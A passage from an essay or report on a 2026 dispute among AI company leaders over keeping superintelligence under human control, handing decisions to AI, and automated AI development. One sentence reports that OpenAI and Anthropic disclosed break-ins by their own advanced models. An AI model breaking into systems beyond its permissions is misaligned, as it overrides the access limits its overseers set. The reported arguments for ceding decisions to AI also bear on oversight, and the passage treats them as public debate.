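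But the first product on his list is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act and be productive. That covers so much of life that it is hard to call domain-specific. He also acknowledged that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than his. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission" and reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Yet he told Goldman and Kahn that the White House's AI adviser was "totally right" to want acceleration, and that companies should go as fast as they could without doing harm.

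### The dispute of November 2026

Over the following year, companies competed to promise human control of AI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes rival blueprints for superintelligence that differed on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed break-ins by their own advanced models. In September, Nadella said that superintelligence must "help humanity" and stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that Suleyman believed the way Anthropic trains its model could make AI impossible to control.

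The argument became sharper on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity will hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once self-driving cars are shown to be safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. By the same reasoning, if AI can one day prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, insisting on human control could lead to avoidable deaths. This takes the argument about human–machine teams to its conclusion, that there may be no reason to keep a human who makes the result worse.

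Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

Mills relied on unnamed sources for what Anthropic's employees believe, but Amodei had spoken on the record. In February he had told the New York Times that people will want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

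Amodei replied within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought Mills had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He called the first "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, but thought the second would often be desirable and sometimes needed limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

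Amodei's distinction is useful because the companies of 2016 had usually treated the two questions as one. He accepted extensive automation but rejected rule by machines. Yet if enough tasks are automated, machines can end up doing something like governing without anyone having decided that they should. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Amodei recognised one version of this problem and wanted limits on AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision. Anthropic is already close to that limit, since it has said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code by September and speeds up work on the next model.

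He also accused his rivals of repeating "slogans like 'human control and agency,' or 'AI should be just a tool,'" without "doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He has some standing to complain, because he wrote about AI accidents as a researcher at Google and sat on the Partnership on AI's first full board. He is also a competitor, and Anthropic had been a public company for about a week. But the reported remarks by Wang and Altman don't commit either company to withholding a product or limiting what its agents may do. Both also have a commercial reason to make such remarks. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash.

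Suleyman took Amodei's side against the slogans, despite having criticised Anthropic's training methods two months earlier. A few days later he offered Axios a more definite rule: "If we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports. A company could actually break that rule, unlike the promise to keep AI a tool. Someone would still have to decide whether a model is aligned, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives increasingly doubt they can safely slow down on their own.
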